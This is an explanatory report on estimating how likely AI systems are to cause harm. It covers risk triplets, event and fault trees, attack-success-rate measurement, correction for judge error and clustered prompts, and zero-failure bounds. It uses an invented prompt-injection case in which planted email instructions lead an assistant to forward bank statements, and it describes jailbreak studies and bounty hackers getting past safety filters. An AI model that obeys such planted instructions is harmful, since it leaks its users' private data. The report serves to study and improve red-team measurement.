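# Estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm: red-teaming, incident records and expert judgement

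## What an estimate of AI harm has to state

An estimate of the likelihood of harm from an AI system is a number that states either how often a bad outcome will happen once people use the system or how confident anyone can be that it will happen at all. Developers need such numbers to decide whether to release a system and which safeguards to build first. Insurers need them to set premiums, and regulators need them to compare systems. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

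Engineers first developed methods for estimating the likelihood of harm for spacecraft and nuclear power stations, where they could break a machine down into parts, find out how often each part fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a modern AI system cannot be broken down this way. Its behaviour results from training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit data, so its developers have no blueprint from which to work out when it will fail. Estimates for AI therefore rely mainly on deliberate attempts to make the system fail, records of past incidents, and the judgement of experts.

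### Risk as a set of scenarios

The Society for Risk Analysis, soon after its founding, asked a committee to define the word "risk". The committee worked at it for four years and gave up, as Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. Kaplan himself had already proposed, with a colleague, the definition that textbooks and much of the AI literature now use. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the matter into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

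R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

People often reduce this list to a single figure by multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding the results. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars and the certain loss of a thousand dollars give the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. This fuller form is important for AI systems because the same chatbot can insult a customer and help somebody make a poison, and an average of the two harms is not useful.

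### Frequency and degree of belief

The *p* in the triplet can be a frequency or a degree of belief, and statisticians have argued over these two meanings for about two centuries. A frequency is the share of repeated trials that had a given result, such as the share of tasks that went wrong. A degree of belief is how confident someone is in a statement, and it also applies to events that can happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "probability" for degrees of belief and used frequencies to set the scale. If a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is claiming to be equally confident that it will win.

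Estimates of AI harm usually need both ideas at once. A system will have some frequency of failure in use, but nobody knows it in advance, so an analyst has to spread belief over several possible frequencies. Suppose the analyst finds it equally likely that a system fails once in 1,000 tasks and once in 100,000. The probability of failure on the next task is the average of the two, weighted by belief:

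0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000505, or about 1 in 2,000.

(With a continuous range of frequencies φ, the sum becomes the integral ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.) The figure of 1 in 2,000 is right for a bet on the next task but is a poor forecast for a million tasks, because the analyst expects either about 1,000 failures or about 10, and almost certainly not 500. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to report the whole distribution, for instance by giving a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true one does not exceed.

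Belief also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. As far as he knew, reaching for his letters carried no risk. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, but people who assess AI systems rarely have the same evidence. A developer with usage logs and an outside researcher without them can give very different estimates for the same system without either being mistaken.

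### What "a 3% risk" leaves out

Take an invented example. An email assistant built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more) reads its customers' mail, drafts replies and sends them. It does 120 million tasks a year. An attacker can send a customer an email with instructions to the assistant hidden in the text, for example to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. The harm to estimate is that private data leaves an account because the assistant obeyed the planted instructions. Four things have to happen in turn:

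1. the assistant meets a planted email in the course of a task;
2. it complies with the instructions;
3. the filter that checks outgoing messages misses the result;
4. the message contains private data.

The company behind this invented assistant might announce a 3% risk of a leak. If it means that 3% of tasks cause a leak, customers face 3.6 million leaks a year. If it means a 3% chance of at least one leak in the year, they face about one leak every 33 years, a rate more than a hundred million times lower. If it means that 3% of the attacks in its own tests succeeded, the number of leaks customers face is still unknown.

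To settle what its estimate means, the company first has to define the *harm event*, the specific outcome whose likelihood it is estimating, including a severity threshold and a time period. The definition should make clear, for example, whether a leaked first name counts. In the invented example, one message containing private data is enough, whatever the consequences for the customer. Another company might count only leaks that cost somebody money, and it would report a lower figure for an identical assistant.

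The *exposure* is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. Here it is 120 million tasks, but the company could instead count customers or planted emails. If most tasks involve no planted email, the rate per planted email will be far higher than the rate per task, so the company cannot apply a rate from a test to a year of use without knowing its denominator.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers normally give a probability per unit of time, such as a year. Leaving out the period makes small risks look smaller than they are. A 1% chance per year grows to nearly 10% over ten years if the years are independent.

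An estimate also has to state which safeguards were in place. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. For the invented assistant, a leak rate measured with the outgoing filter off is not an estimate of the leak rate with it on. Developers often test without some of their safeguards, for good reasons, and a reader who misses this will mistake the result for the risk with all the safeguards on.

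Finally, an estimate has to state whether it measures total risk or an increase in risk. Total risk counts every harm event, while an increase in risk counts only the harm that would not have happened without the system. The two differ even in the email example, where the harm event cannot occur without an assistant. Some of these attackers would otherwise have tricked the customer directly with a fake login page and got the same bank statement, so the rise in stolen data is smaller than the number of leaks through the assistant. Kaplan and Garrick went further and argued that nobody can call a risk acceptable without comparing the costs, benefits and risks of the available options.

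### Which evidence supplies which part

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make an AI system fail or misbehave. For the invented assistant, a red team would write many planted emails and count how often the assistant obeys them. This can show how likely the later steps on the path are once an attack arrives, and it often reveals scenarios that nobody had listed. It cannot show how often attacks happen, because the team itself decided to attack.

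An *incident record* is a collection of past harms compiled from news reports, company disclosures or complaints. It is the best evidence that a scenario is real, and often the only evidence of how much damage it does. To estimate a frequency from it, an analyst also needs the exposure, which these records seldom include, and some idea of how many incidents went unreported.

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting probabilities from people who know the subject, usually along with their reasons and uncertainty. It can fill any gap in the estimate, including quantities for which no data exist, such as the number of criminals who will plant emails next year. The result is a degree of belief, and its quality is limited by what the experts know.

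Wisakanto and colleagues show how such evidence should enter an estimate. If a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, the assessor judges how closely the test conditions resemble the scenario in question and records the 30% as partial evidence for that one step. The other steps need their own evidence. Most public attempts at risk estimation are capability tests, and Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace that model's output.

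### Drawing the path from cause to harm

All of this assumes that someone has drawn the path. Kaplan advised starting with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned, because each thing that can go wrong is a departure from it. The invented assistant is supposed to read an email, do what its owner wants and ignore anyone else's orders. Analysts commonly draw the departures in three ways.

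An *event tree* runs forward from an initiating event and splits at every later step. Let the initiating event be that the assistant opens a planted email. It either ignores the instructions or complies. If it complies, the filter either stops the message or misses it, and a message that gets through either contains private data or does not. The tree has four ends, of which only one is the harm event. The probability of reaching that end is the product of the probabilities along the branch, each of them conditional on the steps before it. Per task, with M for meeting a planted email, C for compliance, F for a miss by the filter and D for private data in the message:

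P(leak) = P(M) × P(C | M) × P(F | M, C) × P(D | M, C, F)

The vertical bar means "given that". It is easy to overlook and does a great deal of the work.

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards, using "and" where several things must all happen and "or" where any one of them is enough. Private data leaves the account if the assistant complies *and* the filter misses the message *and* the message contains private data. The filter may miss the message because it is out of service, *or* because it misjudges the text, *or* because the assistant uses a route the filter does not cover, such as a calendar invitation. Independent probabilities multiply under an "and" and, if they are small, nearly add up under an "or". For example, two independent causes with chances of 1% and 2%, joined by "or", give 2.98%. Working backwards is a good way to find causes like the calendar invitation,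 which someone following one attack forward may never come across.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each one to those it influences and a table of conditional probabilities at every node. It can show one cause affecting several steps. In the email example, a node for the attacker's skill would have arrows to the assistant's compliance and to the filter's miss, since a skilled attacker writes instructions that fool the assistant and disguises the outgoing message. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. A Bayesian network requires more numbers, however, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave simpler methods for building such networks and setting their probabilities to future research.

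### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers find the hazards, trace sequences of events, and estimate likelihood and severity along with the uncertainty in both. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the chains of events that could damage a reactor core. Public work on AI risk has so far mostly covered single domains, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and according to Touzet and colleagues it usually leaves out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

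Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a broad catalogue covering a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect. For each entry, the assessors look for harm from things the system does well and from things it does badly. The invented email assistant could cause harm in both ways, because it follows instructions well enough to carry out the theft but is too poor at telling whose instructions they are. In a similar example from the paper, an attacker plants a document in the collection an AI system draws its answers from. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions inside, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider.

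The assessors write down their evidence and assumptions for each step, and choose a band instead of a single number for the outcome. Most likelihood bands are a factor of ten wide. The six severity bands begin at one death or 10 million dollars of damage and end at 500 million deaths. The assessors also record the time frame, commonly one or five years, and the safeguards they assumed, which supplies much of the information missing from the bare "3%".

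Bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision, but assessors who use them can still confuse units. The framework defines likelihood over the whole time frame of the assessment, but the examples it gives to help assessors pick a band include a home run in one turn at bat, a lightning strike in one year and a jackpot on one lottery ticket. An assessor who compares a failure with a chance of 1 in 50 million per task to the lottery ticket will pick the second-lowest band. If the system does 100 million independent tasks in the period, the chance of at least one such failure is about 86%, which belongs in the highest band.

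The framework is also deliberately cautious. If a team still disagrees after comparing reasons, it adopts the highest estimate, and the summary for each group of scenarios shows the maximum. This protects against understating a danger, but it also means readers should not expect the results to match how often things go wrong. As of the 2025 paper, the accompanying tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and illustrative case studies were still to come, so the case for the method rests on its record in other industries and on how sensible its rules are. The project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, adds that AI may change faster than assessors can finish their work.

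### Unlisted scenarios and steps that fail together

A scenario tree contains only the scenarios its analysts thought of. Critics raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 estimate of accident risks at nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick accepted it and proposed adding a category for all other scenarios, with its own probability. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this approach. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about the extra category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet (otherwise it would have its own entry). They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate the category's probability from that.

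The number carries some weight for reactors because it rests on many years of operation. A new AI model may have been in use for only a few weeks. Nobody watches for a failure that nobody has imagined, so one may already have happened unnoticed. Kaplan and Garrick also replied that every alternative has unlisted scenarios, so these cannot count against one option alone. This works if the gaps in the lists are of similar size, but a company that replaces ten-year-old mail software with the invented assistant is swapping a small gap for a large one.

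The other weakness is that multiplying the separate probabilities treats the events as independent. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. As an illustration, suppose an attack must get past two filters, and one attack in ten comes from a skilled attacker. Each filter misses half of the skilled attacks and 1% of the others, so each misses 5.9% of all attacks. Multiplying 5.9% by 5.9% suggests that about 0.35% get past both. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as many, because most attacks that get past the first filter are skilled, and the second filter also misses half of those. The second filter therefore misses 43% of the attacks that get past the first.

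The invented email assistant has the same problem between its second and third steps. Its developers need the outgoing filter's miss rate on messages that the assistant wrote after obeying a planted email. If they instead test the filter on ordinary slips, such as a customer's careless attachment, they will probably get a lower rate, and the estimate will be too low by a factor that the tree does not show.

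## What a red-team success rate measures

In the invented email example, four steps lead to a leak. The easiest one for a red team to test is whether the assistant obeys a planted email once it has opened it. Suppose the company's red team writes 50 templates for such emails, makes 20 variants of each, and sends each of the 1,000 emails once, with the outgoing filter switched off. Another language model, acting as the judge, reads what the assistant did and marks 30 attempts as successes. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a stated judge counts as successful. Here it is 3%.

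That figure depends on the whole test, not only on the assistant. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sampling will change the number even if the model stays the same. For the email assistant, better attackers, different templates, a stricter judge or a working filter would each change the 3% figure.

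The success rate also depends on the rule for when to stop. Suppose a team has two goals, and an attempt succeeds half the time on one and 1% of the time on the other. If the team makes 100 attempts at each, it can expect 25.5% of all attempts to succeed. If it instead stops working on a goal after one success or 100 failures, it will make on average about two attempts at the easy goal and 63 at the hard one, and only about 2.5% of its attempts will succeed.

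### One test, four rates

Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Suppose the 50 templates in the invented test serve ten goals, such as getting hold of a bank statement or a password-reset link, with five templates for each. The same 1,000 attempts could then give all of these rates:

| What the team counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
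| Templates that worked at least once in 20 attempts | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| Goals achieved at least once in 100 attempts | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Whole campaigns with at least one success | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All of these rates are valid, and the right one to use depends on the attacker the company has in mind. A criminal who sends one email to each of a million customers will succeed at roughly the rate per attempt. Someone who keeps attacking a single executive's mailbox will succeed at a rate closer to the rate per goal. The rate per goal grows with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the company reports that number too.

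The rate per prompt also differs from the rate per response if the team sends each prompt several times. Kaur's example is the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported that on four of them, or 1.2%, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. The rate per response is closer to users' experience because users see individual responses.

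In a campaign, a tester adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it takes a hundred messages, because the messages are not independent of each other. To get a rate per campaign, the company has to repeat the whole exercise from the start with different people who don't know the earlier results.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a *threat model*, which specifies what counts as success, how often each attack goal comes up, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with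 three-year survival on the old one would not show that the new drug is better. *Measurement validity* means that each test measures the probability it is meant to measure.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a study of jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model answer requests it should refuse. The study reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, while another called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) succeeded on 31%. For GCG, the researchers ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request, then generated one answer. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight answers under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring program to pick the most harmful. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98%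 of the time. Much of the gap between the two attacks may therefore come from the number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study, with 49 answers per request under each setting. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random). The share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but they raised others from almost no chance to a slight one, which was enough for more requests to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

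Researchers tested the simplest possible attack, repeating the request. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. The model gave at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak's success rate is weak evidence that it works unless it is clearly higher than the rate from repetition.

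Harmless prompts can make a success rate less valid, because a model that answers them scores badly without having done anything dangerous. In that comparison of 17 jailbreaks, one supposedly harmful request was to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests under "political activities", one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

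A comparison between systems can also fail because of the judge. In another of their examples, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. A buyer would pick the system with the 46% rate, though it is no safer. Giving every model the same prompts, as standard benchmark tests do, is therefore not enough to make their scores comparable.

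### How far judges disagree

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges taken from published red-teaming papers over identical answers. The answers came from two Llama models under the GCG attack, 1,040 in all. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. For four of the judges, the paper's counts make it possible to work out the *sensitivity* (the share of real successes the judge catches) and the *specificity* (the share of failures it correctly passes over):

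| Judge | Missed, of 48 successes | False alarms, of 992 failures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes fairly close to the right total, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Of the 58 answers it flagged, 45 were false alarms, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

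The choice of judge also changed which model looked weaker. Hand labelling gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. For a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

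Some of this is error, but some is disagreement about what counts as a success. Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two of the judges flagged it as violent, and two others let it pass as parody. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Similarly, someone at the invented company has to decide beforehand whether an attack succeeds if the assistant drafts the message with the bank statement but doesn't send it.

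One person wrote the hand labels, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than as the truth. Large differences between attacks were also visible even with inaccurate judges. Another attack, which disables a model's ability to refuse by altering its internal workings, scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG, depending on which of the eight judges was used. Judge error matters most for small rates and small differences, which are usually what a company has to work with once its system is reasonably safe.

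### Correcting for the judge

If the company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the rate. The judge's count consists of the real successes it catches plus the failures it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

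Suppose the judge in the invented email test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Correcting the observed 3% for these errors gives (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.89, or about 2.2%. Roughly ten of the 30 successes were false alarms, and the judge missed about two real ones. If the specificity were 97% instead, the estimate would be zero, because a judge that wrongly flags 3% of failures would report about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts even if the assistant had never obeyed.

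It is hard to tell whether a judge's specificity is 99% or 97%. If the judge correctly labels 198 of 200 attempts known to have failed, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 96.4% to 99.7%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) With that check, the company could not tell whether its corrected rate should be 2.2% or zero. Lee and colleagues therefore give an interval for the true rate that includes uncertainty about both the judge and the attacks. At low success rates, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity, so people should spend most of their labelling time on failed attacks, even though red teams naturally look at successful ones.

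Some real judges have much lower specificity than this. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, compared its judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the danger or suggested alternatives. With a judge like that, a model that always refused in this style could show a success rate of 14% or more.

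Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the assistant never fulfils a goal, a judge with a specificity of 99% will still produce at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts 63% of the time. Several of the eight "achieved" goals in the table of the invented test may be false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. It compared common judges with about 6,600 human labels on answers from attacked models, and the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the best benefited most from the judges' mistakes. The researchers corrected the published rates using the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. Since people had labelled only flagged answers, this correction removes false alarms but cannot restore the successes that the judge missed.

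The correction formula also requires the judge's error rates for the system under test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction holds when the mix of successes and failures changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really a success. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. He measures a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When error rates differ between models like this, applying one set to both can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that makes the wrong ranking look conclusive. The exam questions were unrelated to safety, but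 the same arithmetic applies to attacks. The invented company should label a new sample whenever it changes the assistant.

### Related prompts count for less

The 1,000 emails in the invented test are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the assistant sees through one variant of a template, it will probably see through many of the others. Statisticians met this problem in household surveys, where neighbours resemble each other, and measure it with the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have had with independent observations. For groups of equal size it is approximately

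design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between templates. If ρ is 0, the variants behave independently, and if it is 1, all variants of a template succeed or fail together, so each template counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that adjust for this correlation.

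With 20 variants and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give as much information, is 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345. If all 1,000 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the observed 3% would run from about 2.1% to 4.3%. With an effective sample size of 345, it runs from about 1.7% to 5.4%, which is roughly 1.7 times as wide (the square root of 2.9). Both intervals use the Wilson formula, which suits low rates better than the standard formula.

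Adding more variants of each template would hardly help. With ρ at 0.1, 50 templates can never provide more information than 500 independent attempts, however many variants each has, whereas 1,000 unrelated templates with one email each would count as 1,000 independent attempts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks and warns that the standard corrections understate the uncertainty when a test draws on only a few sources.

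The figure of 345 is an approximation. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into exact confidence interval formulas, because those require a whole number of independent trials. A statistical model that lets each template have its own success rate is better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of this kind gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

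The two corrections can be applied together. Suppose people have also checked the judge on 200 real successes and found it right on 180. Putting this result, the 200 failures and the effective sample size into Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 5.1% for the true rate. The observed rate of 3%, from 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, is therefore much more precise than the evidence here supports.

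### Finding faults and measuring them

Red teams often do not need a rate. One successful attack proves that a fault exists, and if a person can open the outgoing message and see the bank statement, nobody has to estimate a judge's specificity. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism. Red teams also find faults that nobody had listed. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its new AI features. Many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the safety filters through creativity and persistence.

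CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. It described the results as a snapshot under specific conditions and said that red-teaming of language models, as currently practised, does not quantify risk. Ofcom adds that people can use these models in endless ways, that real attackers may spend hours on attempts that testers have no time to imitate, and that human reviewers tire (one interviewee put the limit at about 20 hours of material). It also considers results hard to compare across exercises, because each team designs its own attacks. It still advises companies to calculate attack success rates and set thresholds for what is unsafe.

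This advice makes sense only if the company plans the test as a measurement. It would have to define success, describe the population of attacks it wants to measure, draw its prompts from that population, fix the number of attempts and the stopping rule in advance, and check the judge against human labels. The resulting rate would be an estimate for that population, with a margin of error. Kaur similarly argues that red-team evaluations support claims that match their design, and offers a template for reporting them. CSET objected to current practice, so its position is closer to Kaur's than it sounds. Current practice still falls well short of this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

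Even a planned red-team test cannot prove that no attack will succeed. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from, and a success rate for this year's planted emails does not cover a trick that someone invents next year. If no attack in the test succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero within the population sampled.

A fixed plan can also keep a red team from finding unlisted faults. A team that has to send 1,000 emails chosen in advance cannot drop them to pursue a promising trick with calendar invitations. The company can get the benefits of both exploration and planning by letting testers explore freely first and then measuring the attacks they discover under a fixed plan. It should write new emails for the measurement, because the emails kept from the exploration were selected for having worked, and a rate based on them would be too high.

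## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the company behind the invented email assistant retrains it after the red-team test, writes 1,000 new planted emails and sends each one once. This time the assistant obeys none of them. An assistant that obeys one planted email in 5,000 would pass this test about 82% of the time.

### The rule of three

A clean result does rule out high failure rates. If the assistant obeys each planted email with probability p, and the emails are independent of each other, the chance that it obeys none of n emails is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

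(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

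AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 0.71%, so a laboratory should state which kind it used.)

For the invented assistant, 1,000 tests with no failures do not rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If it receives 2,400 planted emails a year, it would obey about 7 of them at that rate, though not all of these would become leaks. In general, n tests with no failures do not rule out up to about 3N/n failures in N real occasions. To lower this limit to one obeyed email a year, the company would need about 7,200 tests with no failures, three times the number of planted emails it expects in a year.

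The probability that the rate is below 0.3% depends on both the test result and what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The bound assumes that the judge catches every success and that the emails are unrelated. If the judge caught only 90% of successes, the bound would rise slightly, to 0.33%. Related emails can raise it much more. If the 1,000 emails came from 50 templates, and all variants of a template succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 5.8%.

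### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over flight controls. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less strict than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

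In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a test with no failures must run three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

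Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem. The faults that cause the most failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and then the earlier testing is a poor guide to the repaired version. Likewise, retraining the invented assistant can change how it responds to emails that it used to handle well.

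Butler and Finelli also considered running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers have to test the combined system, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same failure rate.

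*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applies the exact bound to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same standard for injuries requires only about 4 million miles without one.

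AI developers can test faster than car makers, because they can run many copies of a language model at once and don't have to wait for rare situations to come up. Butler and Finelli allowed for testing that runs faster than real use. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate in about 16 months. The invented assistant meets only six or seven planted emails a day, so 7,200 tests are feasible. But if a fault could show up in any of its 120 million yearly tasks, the company would need 360 million tests without a failure to show that it should expect no more than one such failure a year.

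When testing cannot show that a failure rate is as low as required, engineers have either relied on other evidence or lowered the requirement. Aviation authorities certified software based on good development practice, without requiring a failure rate. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

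### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur tries to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound does not show. The measure is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is dangerous before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research arm of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary. Recomputing the figures below from the formulas gives the same results.

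For a clean result in n independent tests, the ratio is

((1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

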